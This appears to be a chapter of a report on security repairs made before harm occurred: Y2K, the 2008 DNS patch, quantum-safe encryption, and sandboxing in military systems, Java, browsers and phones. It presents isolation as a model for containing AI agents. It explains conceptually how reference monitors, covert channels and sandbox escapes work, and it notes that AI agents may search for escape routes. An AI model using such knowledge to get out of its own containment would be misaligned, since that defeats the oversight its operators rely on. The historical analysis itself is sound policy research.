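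## Repairs made before the harm: Y2K, the 2008 DNS flaw and quantum-safe encryption

The White House called software attestations "unproven" before it dropped them, and many people thought the same of the far more expensive repair of the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars to keep their computers working on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong that day. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste?* recalled that television commentators soon decided the public had been duped.

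The Y2K repairs, a 2008 fix to the Internet's naming system and the current move to encryption that resists quantum computers all began before anyone had suffered serious harm. They are evidence against even the weaker claim that people build software defences only after some kind of harm.

### The two-digit year

In the early 1960s, memory for an IBM 7094 computer cost about $1 per byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). Programmers saved space by storing 1965 as 65. The committee noted that programmers expected the Year 2000 problem to disappear as owners replaced old systems, but many owners kept them.

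After midnight on 31 December 1999, such a program might read 00 as 1900. A bank's computer calculating the age of a 1995 loan would subtract 95 from 0 and get minus 95 years instead of five. The program might then stop, or it might pass a wrong figure on to other programs.

The repair was simple in principle. Programmers could expand each year to four digits, or have the program read two-digit years in a set range, such as 00 to 29, as 2000 to 2029. But they had to find every date in millions of lines of old code, change it and test the result. If the fault was in a chip inside a machine, the owner had to replace the hardware, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*.

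Nobody knows exactly what the work cost. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* put the worldwide cost at $200 billion to $500 billion, including $100 billion in the United States. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) put it near £400 billion, then more than $600 billion. Companies also found their costs hard to predict. The Senate committee reported that AT&T had raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

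### Why companies paid before anything broke

Every organisation with old software had to act. Most paid for their own repairs and also stood to gain from them, because a company whose billing system failed would lose its own money. The firm in the earlier example waited because it did not know whether the threat was real. With Y2K, an owner could find out in an afternoon by setting the clock on a copy of a system forward to January 2000, and nobody could postpone the date.

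Even so, many executives were slow to act. In early 1999 the Senate committee complained that they still saw Y2K as a technical matter that did not need their attention. Regulators and Congress applied pressure. Bank regulators inspected banks' preparations, and the Senate committee observed that financial services had received more oversight than any other industry. A House subcommittee gave federal agencies public grades. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, told listed companies to inform investors about the state of their repairs, the expected cost and the risks, which let investors compare preparations they normally could not see.

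A company also depended on its suppliers. Robert Bennett, the senator who chaired the special committee, warned in June 1998 that every American organisation might fix its own computers and still have major problems. He could not say whether the result would be a minor disruption or a worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*.

Customers therefore asked suppliers whether their products would work, but a supplier's lawyers might advise silence, since a frank answer could become evidence in a lawsuit. Congress tried to remove this obstacle in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The law made it harder to sue a company over an honest statement about Y2K that turned out to be wrong. It also let competitors share information about repairs with less fear of antitrust charges. It did not excuse a company whose product failed. Nor did the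 law end the secrecy. In December 1999, Anderson wrote in *The Millennium Bug* that many organisations had spent a fortune and still refused to share their findings.

### Whether the repair was necessary

Critics pointed to Italy, Paraguay, South Korea and Russia, which spent little and seemed to fare about as well as the United States. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concluded that most of the worldwide spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. There had been signs of this beforehand. The research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would occur before 2000, but Quiggin's *Y2K* noted that 1999 passed without a serious incident, even at organisations that had done little. Anderson examined the systems at Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments and colleges resemble small and medium-sized businesses, and found reasons not to panic.

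Defenders of the repair had several replies:

- **Dependence on computers.** The CFO argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe relied less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong.
- **Misleading figures.** Critics said that Italy's government had spent only £1.6 million. According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, that was just the running cost of the body that coordinated the work.
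- **Late work and outside help.** Many countries worked hard in the last few months and learned from those that had started early, as *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reported. The same article quoted a Pentagon official who thought his analysts had wrongly assumed that the rest of the world used computers as Americans did.
- **Hidden failures.** Bennett told the Senate that more had gone wrong abroad than the press reported, because people were embarrassed to talk about it (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

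These replies show that comparing countries is a poor test, but not that all the spending was worthwhile. Experts had overestimated the danger. *Why The Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* describes a conference whose participants were surprised by how little had gone wrong. One explanation they gave was that fewer machines with built-in chips were vulnerable than people had feared.

Some critics had recommended "fix on failure", which meant waiting to see what broke. Suppose a firm has 100 programs, 10 of which would fail, and checking and repairing each program costs $10. Repairing all of them in advance costs $1,000. Waiting costs $100 for the 10 repairs, plus any harm from the failures, so it is cheaper unless the failures do more than $90 of harm each on average. A video shop that charged a customer $91,000 in late fees could easily correct the mistake. A bank that could not process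 payments for a week would lose far more, and if thousands of firms had failed in the same week, they would have struggled to find programmers. The critics accepted that systems that depended on exact timing needed special care. Their argument is strong for small offices and schools, but much weaker for banks and telephone networks.

Y2K therefore shows that companies and governments will pay for an enormous repair before the harm occurs, but not that they will spend the money well. The repair was more like a huge patch than a reform, because the job was over once the dates worked. Bennett disbanded his committee on 29 February 2000. Programmers also faced no attackers looking for the dates they had missed.

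### The flaw that Dan Kaminsky found

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS) that attackers could exploit. DNS turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. A user's computer sends the name to a server called a resolver, which gets the address from other servers and stores it for a while.

The resolver labelled each query with one of 65,536 numbers and accepted the first reply with the same number. A forger who guessed the number and replied before the real server could send everyone who used that resolver to a fake website. Specialists had known this for years but considered the attack slow, because a forger whose reply arrived too late had to wait, often for a day, until the resolver's stored copy of the real answer expired and it sent a new query.

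Kaminsky realised that a forger could start new races without waiting, by asking for names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. A winning reply could include false directions for the whole of example.com. If the forger fits 100 guesses into each race, the chance of winning one race is only about 0.15%. But the chance of winning at least one reaches 50% after about 450 races, and a computer can start those very quickly.

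Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, who had written much of the most widely used DNS software. Vixie recalled that Kaminsky explained it in 20 seconds and answered his objections in another 20, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected many companies' products. If one company had repaired its own product first, the repair might have revealed the attack to people who could use it against the others.

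On 31 March, Kaminsky and Vixie brought the main suppliers, including Microsoft and Cisco, to a secret meeting at Microsoft's headquarters. The security company Sophos reported that US-CERT, the government's response team, helped organise the effort. Kaminsky had to tell the suppliers exactly how the attack worked. Otherwise, as Schneier pointed out in *The DNS Vulnerability*, they would not have believed him.

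The suppliers agreed to make the resolver send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of tens of thousands of numbered channels on a computer. The forger then has to guess both the port and the number, which takes tens of millions of races instead of 450. The weakness was already known, and the programmer Daniel J. Bernstein had built this defence into his own DNS software years earlier, but most suppliers acted only when they learned of a fast, practical attack, which no criminal had yet used.

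Suppliers paid for the new software themselves. Kaminsky told VentureBeat that none of them objected to the expense, because they understood how serious the flaw was. They released their patches together on 8 July 2008. After the Morris worm, by contrast, some suppliers had taken more than a month to fix flaws that an attacker had already used.

### The leak, and the slower repair

Kaminsky planned to keep the details secret for a month while customers installed the patch, but the details leaked after 13 days, on 21 July. Other researchers published working attack code two days later. According to CircleID's timeline (2008), the first possible attacks came on 28 July, and on 30 July one of the people who had written attack code became a victim of it. eWeek's *Researcher Urges Prompt Patch to Fix DNS Flaw* traced the leak to a blog entry that its publisher quickly took down. Schneier thought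 a leak was inevitable because too many people knew the secret and others were clever enough to work it out.

The patch still reached many organisations in time. On 6 August, Kaminsky said that most of the Fortune 500 had protected their machines (Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008)). But in one group of servers that researchers monitored, 62% were vulnerable at the start and 25% still were after a month, when patching had mostly stopped. Kaminsky told his audience that they had narrowly escaped harm and could not count on staying lucky (Jackson's *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* (2008)).

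Random ports made forgery harder but did not let a resolver recognise a forged answer. DNSSEC, which engineers had been working on since the 1990s, makes this possible. The owner of a domain signs its records, and the resolver rejects any answer without a valid signature. Kaminsky's discovery gave the engineers a new argument for DNSSEC. The operators of the DNS root, the top of the naming system, began signing its records in 2010. But by the mid-2020s, owners had signed well under a tenth of .com domains.

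DNSSEC needed action from millions of people, and each gained little by going first. Signing a domain is useless if resolvers don't check the signature, and checking achieves little if few domains are signed. A mistake in signing can also make a website unreachable. The 2008 patch probably weakened the case for DNSSEC by removing the most urgent danger. Kaminsky's demonstration led a small group of suppliers to release a patch quickly, but it wasn't enough to get DNSSEC widely adopted.

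### Messages recorded now and read later

The move to quantum-safe encryption is a deeper reform of this kind, and it began with a mathematical proof. Two computers that have never communicated can agree on a secret key over an open line, usually by using RSA or elliptic curves. These methods rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could reverse these calculations quickly.

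Nobody is known to have such a machine. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told US agencies that one might appear in the coming decade. But a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them when the machine arrives. The physicist and mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and the machine arrives in z years, then some secrets will come out too early whenever

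x + y > z.

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the old encryption takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break it arrives in 12. The last messages with the old encryption go out in year 5 and should stay secret until year 15, but a spy who saved them can read them in year 12. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, carry less of this risk, because a forger usually needs the quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures.

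When NIST started looking for a replacement in 2016, no method was ready for general use. NIST asked cryptographers around the world to submit methods and attack each other's, and it accepted 69 entries for the first round. One entry, SIKE, lasted until 2022, when two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In August 2024, NIST released three standards, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. One is for agreeing on keys and two are for signatures.

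### Deadlines that keep moving forward

President Trump signed an order on post-quantum cryptography, the official name for quantum-safe encryption, on 22 June 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) set dates for the most important civilian systems and called for a rule that would bind contractors. The previous federal goal was 2035.

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
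|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new US national security systems | Meet the National Security Agency's quantum-safe requirements | 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Use the new method for agreeing on keys | End of 2030 |
| The same agencies and systems | Use the new signatures | End of 2031 |
| Federal contractors covered by the planned rule | Follow NIST's standards | End of 2030 |
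| US agencies, for their remaining systems | Complete the move | 2035 |
| Governments of Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK | Reach milestones for critical systems | 2028 to 2030 |
| Google and Microsoft | Complete their own move | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | Complete its own move | 2027, previously 2029 |

NIST warned that the US dates for moving to quantum-safe encryption "leave little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). It published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October 2026. According to Ivezic (2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), the plan discourages using RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every key length that NIST had approved. Ivezic also counted official milestones in 24 jurisdictions and noted that regulators keep choosing earlier dates (2026, *PQC Migration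 Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*).

Vought, who wrote the instructions for carrying out Trump's order, had cancelled the attestation requirement five months earlier. National security probably explains much of the difference in treatment, but the new encryption is also easier to check. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, offers a tool that tests whether a given public site supports it, while buyers had no such test for an attestation.

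The order included no new money for agencies. Officials estimated in 2024 that the work would cost civilian agencies about $7.1 billion over ten years. Vought told them to fit it into upgrades they had already planned.

### Fast for browsers, slow for everyone else

Browser makers and large networks could switch many users to quantum-safe encryption at once, and most users only had to let their browsers update. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reported that support among visitors' connections to its network rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) counted all requests, including those from bots, and found that the share using the new encryption rose from 32% in the third quarter of 2025 to 57% a year later.

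Cloudflare also connects to its customers' own servers, and only about 10% of those supported the new method in February 2026, up from under 1% at the start of 2025. Much of this growth, too, was probably due to a few programmers, who had turned on the new method by default in OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed bug, and in several similar libraries. Server owners could then get it with a routine update.

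MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found in October that suppliers were already shipping products with the new way of agreeing on keys but were further behind on signatures (Ivezic, 2026, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*). The new signatures are longer and work only if everyone who has to check them can read them.

### A new warning in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to move faster. According to its statement, quoted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), leading AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The headline went further than the statement. The NSA did not say which systems were affected, and the agency and two other government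 bodies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto, 2026). Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported the call to move faster. A day later Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline forward by two years, citing research that AI had accelerated.

Anthropic had also just published new mathematics on the lattice problems behind much of the new encryption. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) said that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and take longer than the life of the galaxy. But any method may turn out to have a flaw, as SIKE did. Vought's instructions therefore require "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that their owners can replace the encryption by changing a setting instead of rewriting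 the program. The next repair will be much cheaper for an agency that does this now.

Nobody has publicly shown that a spy has read a message with a quantum computer, so by that measure the move to quantum-safe encryption is early. But Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, so part of the harm may already have happened. Coker reported warnings that a code-breaking quantum computer could appear within five years. If one arrives in 2031, the old encryption will have failed to protect any recorded message sent after 2006 that was supposed to stay secret for 25 years. The earliest of those messages would date from about a decade before NIST began its search for a replacement.

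## Isolation built in early: secure operating systems, Java, browsers and phones

Isolation limits what a program can do through any flaw, including those nobody has found yet, whereas correcting two-digit years or replacing weak encryption removes a known flaw. The history of isolation is therefore the closest parallel to the containment of AI agents. The US military began paying for isolation in the early 1970s, after its own experts repeatedly broke into its computers. Companies later built it into Java, web browsers and phones, with very different results.

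### Why the Pentagon started early

Early computers ran one user's job at a time, and defence agencies could keep them in locked vaults. In the 1960s, time-sharing let several people use one machine at once through terminals, so their programs and data shared its memory. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference in 1967 that designers of such systems had to treat users' programs as hostile. That October, the Pentagon set up a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, to recommend safeguards for classified information on shared computers. Its classified 1970 report, later reissued publicly as *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1979), concluded that no existing technology could protect secrets on a computer that people without security clearance also used.

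Some commands wanted such a computer. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews.

The Air Force asked a second panel for solutions. In its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972), the panel urged the Air Force to start a research programme "without delay". *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts the panel's reasons. Test teams had defeated the security of existing systems every time they tried, despite expensive patches. The Air Force was also losing an estimated $100 million a year because it could not safely combine users and information at different security levels on one machine. The proposed programme would cost $8 million,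 about as much as the Air Force was losing each month.

Unlike the firm in the earlier example, the Air Force had little reason to wait, because it owned the secrets, had watched its testers succeed, and was already losing money. It needed no disaster, or even a real attack, to justify the programme. Much of the expected benefit was convenience, since isolation would let it use computers in ways that were otherwise too dangerous.

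### The reference monitor

The panel's main technical idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

- It checks every attempt, with no way around it.
- Other programs cannot tamper with it.
- It is small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The software that does this job is called a security kernel. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions, so a small team could check it thoroughly, which nobody could do for a whole operating system.

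The kernel also needed rules to enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, wrote the most influential set. Their first rule stops users from reading anything above their clearance. But suppose an officer cleared for secret files runs a useful program that also copies those files, without the officer's knowledge, to an unclassified file that a spy can read. The first rule does not prevent this, because the officer is allowed to read the files. The second rule blocks the copy, even if nobody recognises the program as hostile, because a program that can read secret information may not write to anything less secret.

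Real systems needed exceptions. A program that manages printers has to handle documents at every level, so designers had to trust it to break the second rule safely. Programs could also leak secrets without writing anything. Most systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A hostile program could therefore open an unclassified file to signal a 1 or leave it closed to signal a 0, and an accomplice could read each signal by trying to change the file. Designers could slow such leaks but not eliminate them.

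### Few buyers for the safest systems

Some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the main research programme lost its funding in 1976. The Pentagon then decided to test commercial systems instead of paying for special ones, hoping that companies would compete for high ratings. It published its criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of their cover, in August 1983 and reissued them as a formal standard in 1985.

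| Class | What a system needed | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control access to their own files; C2 adds records of what they do | 33 |
| B1 | The system labels information and enforces rules like Bell and LaPadula's | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | Designers build the system around a clearly defined security policy | 11 |
| A1 | Mathematical proof that the design follows the policy | 4 |

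These figures, added up from Lipner's list, include repeat evaluations of the same products. Officials had expected companies to start at C2 and move up, but only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above.

High security ratings took years to earn. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, got its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, began planning a secure system for its VAX machines in 1981 but was not ready for full outside testing until late 1989. By then the hardware was slow and expensive compared with Digital's newer models, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. Lipner, the manager responsible, had served on James Anderson's panel and would later help run Microsoft's security overhaul, but he cancelled the project in 1990 because he thought the market was too small.

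Peters guessed in 1967 that a secure system would cost at most about 10% more to design. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of SCOMP, the first system rated A1, and never recovered its costs. Its marketing staff later estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3 rating. US export controls kept some foreign customers away. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which slow evaluations made secure products expensive and outdated, so buyers chose ordinary ones, and low sales made the secure products more expensive still. Even government agencies would ask for strong security and then waive the requirement.

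Businesses had less use for the higher classes. They did not sort their staff by security clearance, and banks worried more about unauthorised changes to their records than about leaks.

The cheaper features did spread. In 1987 a government committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and most large suppliers had their standard products evaluated. Individual access controls and activity logs are now common, although Lipner doubts that the Orange Book deserves all the credit. A rating could mean little in practice. In 1996, for example, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled.

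The programme shows that a determined customer can start reform early and still fail to spread it. The Pentagon was a large buyer, but not large enough to make companies redesign products that other customers liked as they were.

### Two ways to run a stranger's program

In the mid-1990s, web pages began to include small programs that ran on the reader's computer, usually written by someone the reader had never heard of. Sun Microsystems released the Java language in 1995, and Netscape, the leading browser maker, soon added it to its browser. Java ran these programs, called applets, in a sandbox. In Netscape's browser, an applet could not open the reader's files and was supposed to connect only to the server it came from.

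*JEP 411*, a proposal from Java's maintainers (Mullan, 2021), explains that Java's library code checked with a component called the Security Manager before operations such as opening a file. The Security Manager allowed requests from programs already on the computer and blocked those from applets. Java started with only eight packages of library code, so programmers could add the checks fairly easily.

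Microsoft's competing system, ActiveX, arrived in 1996. Tech Monitor complained that Java applets could not do simple things like save or print a user's work, whereas ActiveX programs could do whatever their developers wanted. ActiveX relied on digital signatures to show who vouched for a program, and the browser then asked the user whether to run it. If the user agreed, nothing limited what the program could do. In *Java Security*, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that hostile code might break Java's sandbox, while ActiveX users might trust too many programs.

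### How ActiveX failed

In January 1997, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, went on live television to demonstrate an attack using an ActiveX program. The program looked for Quicken, a personal finance program, and added a payment to its list of pending transfers. The bank would send the money the next time the victim approved the list. Microsoft responded with a security page on its website and a warning to be careful about downloads, according to American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag*, but the company did not add a sandbox.

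Users could not reliably protect themselves by being careful. In "How Does Java Security Stack Up?", a chapter of *Securing Java*, Gary McGraw and Felten pointed out that a user who trusted the wrong program even once might let it change the security settings and let in every later attack. They expected users to make this mistake, because people who wanted to see dancing pigs would not stop to think about security. Claude Code's users have to make similar choices about what to trust far more often.

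A program signed by an honest developer could also be unsafe. *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (Hopwood, 1997) described a program that its developer wrote for companies' internal networks but that an attacker could use from the Internet. Microsoft finally left ActiveX out of Edge, the browser it released in 2015.

### How Java's sandbox failed

Java's sandbox had security flaws from the start. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), in *Java Security*, found a way around the rule that an applet could connect only to the server it came from. The browser looked up the addresses for the name the applet requested and allowed the connection if one of them matched the applet's server. But an attacker could control the answer to that lookup and list two addresses, one for the attacker's server and one for a machine inside the victim's company. After the browser found the match, the applet,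 already running behind the company's firewall, could connect to that machine. Dean and colleagues built a working applet that used this trick to attack sendmail, the mail program that had helped the Morris worm spread.

"Java Security: From HotJava to Netscape and Beyond" (1996) concluded that Java's Security Manager failed all three requirements for a reference monitor: that it check every access, resist tampering and be verifiable. Library programmers had to remember to call the Security Manager, and if they forgot, Java allowed the action. An applet could alter the data the Security Manager relied on. Nobody could verify the Security Manager, because the Java language had no precise definition.

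Li Gong, who joined Sun in 1996 and led the redesign, confirmed in *Java Security Architecture Revisited* that the first version was fragile. He explained that it decided whether to allow a request partly by counting the steps between itself and the nearest applet code, so a change elsewhere in Java could make it decide wrongly. Outside researchers often reported a new hole on a Friday and gave Sun until noon on Monday before telling the newspapers. These demonstrations, rather than any large loss, kept Sun under pressure to improve the design.

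The new version, released in 1998, applied least privilege to every piece of code. Java allowed a request only if all the code leading to it had permission. If an applet asked the display library to draw text, the library might need to open a font file that the applet had no permission to open. The library's programmer could declare that the library was using its own permission, and Java would then not check the applet's. One Sun engineer found this inconvenient and avoided it by copying system code into his own library, which would have opened a serious security hole if an audit had not caught it.

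Mullan wrote in 2021 that few developers had ever used the design outside the browser, though Gong thought it had stood the test of time. A developer who wanted to protect one folder had to work out every other permission that the program needed. Java's libraries had also grown, and by the time of Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, more than 1,000 methods had to check for permission and more than 1,200 had to raise their own permissions. Maintainers had to review every change to these methods. Few applications switched the system on, and most of those gave their code every permission.

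Attackers also kept finding ways out. In *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, Holzinger, Triller and colleagues examined 87 public attack programs and traced them largely to nine recurring weaknesses. In 2012 the Flashback malware used a Java flaw to infect an estimated 600,000 Macs. Oracle, which had bought Sun, removed the browser plugin from Java in 2018, and version 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025. Mullan and Buckley now advise developers to isolate Java programs with the operating system instead. That barrier lies outside the program, so it does not depend on a thousand separate checks inside Java's libraries.

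### Chrome splits the browser in two

Google's Chrome browser used this kind of barrier when it appeared in September 2008. Most earlier browsers ran as a single program with all the user's rights, so an attacker who found a flaw in the code that displayed images could read the user's files or install malware. Chrome put the riskiest work, such as reading web pages and running their scripts, into separate processes called renderers. The operating system gave a renderer almost no access to files or devices, so to save a download, for example, it had to send a request to the main browser process, which could reject it.

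An attacker who took over a renderer therefore needed a second flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Chrome's designers, including Adam Barth, lead author of the proof about reactive defenders, studied recent flaws in other browsers. They found that about two-thirds were in code that Chrome would have sandboxed.

Chrome's sandbox broke few sites, even though the web was already more than 15 years old, because ordinary web pages had never been allowed to open a user's files. Plugins such as Java and Adobe Flash had broad access, and websites depended on them, so Chrome at first ran them outside the sandbox. Google did not drop the old plugin system completely until 2015.

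Mozilla had a harder time splitting Firefox into separate processes, because its users had installed thousands of add-ons that could change almost any part of the browser. Many of these add-ons stopped working after the split. Mozilla started the project in 2009 but didn't release it to ordinary users until August 2016, and then only to people who had no add-ons at first. In November 2017 it stopped supporting this kind of add-on, which angered many loyal users.

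Even Chrome postponed some isolation. Its first design did not fully separate websites from each other, so a hijacked renderer might read data from another site. Google turned on stronger separation for most desktop users in 2018, after researchers disclosed the Spectre flaws in processors. The change increased Chrome's memory use by 10 to 13%.

### What a phone app may reach

Apple launched the iPhone in 2007 without letting outside developers write apps that ran directly on it. That October, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, promised to allow them but asked for several months to work out how to protect users from viruses and attacks on their privacy. When Apple's App Store opened in July 2008, each app ran in its own sandbox, so a game could read and change its own files but not those of a banking app. Apple also checked apps before selling them.

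Google's Android, released later that year, gave each app a separate user account in Linux, the operating system underneath. Linux already kept users' files separate on shared computers, so Android could use the same protection to separate apps. On Windows, by contrast, a program could normally access everything belonging to the person running it.

Apps often need something outside their sandbox, such as the camera or the user's location, and must request it from the operating system, which may prompt the user for approval. Before installing an app, early versions of Android listed all the permissions it requested, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In 2015, Android began prompting users when an app first needed a sensitive permission and let them refuse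 just that one.

Some permissions came only after harm. Early iPhone apps could read the user's contacts without asking. In February 2012, a developer discovered that the social network Path was uploading its users' entire address books to its servers, and Apple added a permission for contacts later that year.

Permissions work best when users grant them through an ordinary action, such as choosing a file. In 1996, Dean and colleagues warned that users would click through repeated requests. They suggested letting an applet open a trusted window in which the user picked a file, and giving the applet access to only that file. Apple and Google now offer photo pickers that work this way.

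### Why phones could do what desktops could not

Apple and Google had no existing apps that a sandbox could break. Developers who wanted to reach the new customers had to write for the sandbox from the start, and users had never had phone apps that could read each other's files. Apple also controlled the only official way to install an app, so developers could not get around its rules by selling elsewhere.

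Apple had more trouble requiring isolation on the Mac than on the phone, because existing Mac programs already had free access to files and to each other. In 2011 it announced that every program in its Mac App Store would have to run in a sandbox, then postponed the deadline twice, to June 2012. The makers of several popular programs, including the text editor BBEdit, withdrew them from the store and sold them directly to customers. Apple could not stop them without making the Mac useless to many of its owners. It had the same engineers, similar technology and the same commitment to isolation on both devices, but it could make isolation compulsory only on the phone.

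Control over the store lets Apple charge high commissions or exclude competitors, and some developers accuse it of using security as an excuse. But app isolation does not require a single store, since Android sandboxes apps from any source.

### How well the isolation held

Google reported that 0.08% of Android devices that installed apps only from its own store had a harmful app in 2018, compared with 0.68% of those that also used other sources. Both groups had the same sandbox, so the difference probably comes more from Google's screening and its users' habits than from isolation.

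In 2009 the Ikee worm spread between iPhones, but only those whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, installed a remote-access program and kept its default password. No worm has spread across ordinary phones on anything like the scale of Blaster.

The prices of attacks also suggest that isolation works. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. Such attacks usually have to combine several flaws, at least one of which lets the attacker out of the sandbox. Governments still buy them to spy on journalists and politicians, but isolation has made them too expensive to use on most people. Advertised prices also depend on how badly buyers want a particular target, and these prices predate AI agents that can search for escape routes themselves.

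### When isolation is cheap

Google built isolation into Chrome, and phone makers built it into their phones, before their own users suffered harm but long after viruses and worms had caused billions of dollars of damage on Windows. They had learned from other companies' losses, so these cases only partly fit the definition of early reform, and they don't show that designers would have isolated apps without that experience. The Air Force's programme is better evidence of reform before harm, but few buyers wanted the result.

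In all the successful cases, little depended on the access that isolation removed. This affects a firm's decision in the earlier example, where the threat has a 0.3 chance of being real, the first loss is 150 and acting now costs 100. The firm should stop waiting once adding the defence later would cost more than about 183, since 0.3 × (150 + 183) is about 100. Suppose isolation costs 100 to build at any time, but each existing program it breaks costs the firm another 1 in repairs or lost customers. With no such programs, the firm can wait. If it expects to have 84 or more by the time of the attack, it should build the isolation now.

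A company that understood this would isolate its product at launch only if it also believed the product would succeed despite the developers isolation might drive away, since a platform that nobody uses has no software for later isolation to break. With ActiveX, Microsoft put developers first and postponed isolation.

Building isolation in early is not enough to make it succeed. Java had a sandbox from its first release, but it was too strict for many useful programs, and the permissions added later were too complicated for most developers. Phones had a simpler way to grant exceptions, and their market was large enough that developers accepted the remaining restrictions.

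A product's age alone does not determine how hard it is to isolate. Chrome could easily isolate web pages after 15 years because the pages had never had access to files, while Firefox struggled to take existing powers away from its add-ons. Likewise, a developer of AI agents can still easily withhold access years after the product goes on sale if customers have not begun to rely on it.

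## What separates early reform from late reform

Isolation came early where it broke little that people already relied on. That made it affordable, and an affordable fix is one of seven conditions that might explain why some reforms came before the harm and others after it:

- **Deadline.** Everyone could see a date by which they had to finish the work.
- **Proof.** Nobody could seriously dispute the danger.
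- **Fix.** A remedy existed, and those who had to pay for it could afford it.
- **Few actors.** A handful of organisations could protect most users.
- **Own loss.** Those who decided whether to act would suffer much of the loss if they did not.
- **Coordinator.** Some person or body could get everyone to act together.
- **Earlier harm.** A similar technology had already hurt people.

The ratings for late reforms describe the situation just before the harm, because an incident is itself proof of the problem. The ratings for early reforms describe the situation at the time of the decision, and those for stalled reforms describe it just after the event that could have prompted reform.

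| Case | Harm by then | Deadline | Proof | Fix | Few actors | Own loss | Coordinator | Earlier harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | | | | | | | | |
| Pentagon's secure systems, 1972 | Demonstration | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Java's sandbox, 1995 | None | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Y2K repairs | None | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
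| DNS patch, 2008 | Demonstration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome and phone sandboxes, 2008 | None to their own users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum-safe encryption, from 2016 | Demonstration | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Late** | | | | | | | | |
| CERT, 1988 | Near miss | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Microsoft's overhaul, 2002 | Serious incident | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
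| Open-source fund after Heartbleed, 2014 | Serious incident | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| US federal software rules, 2021 | Serious incident | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
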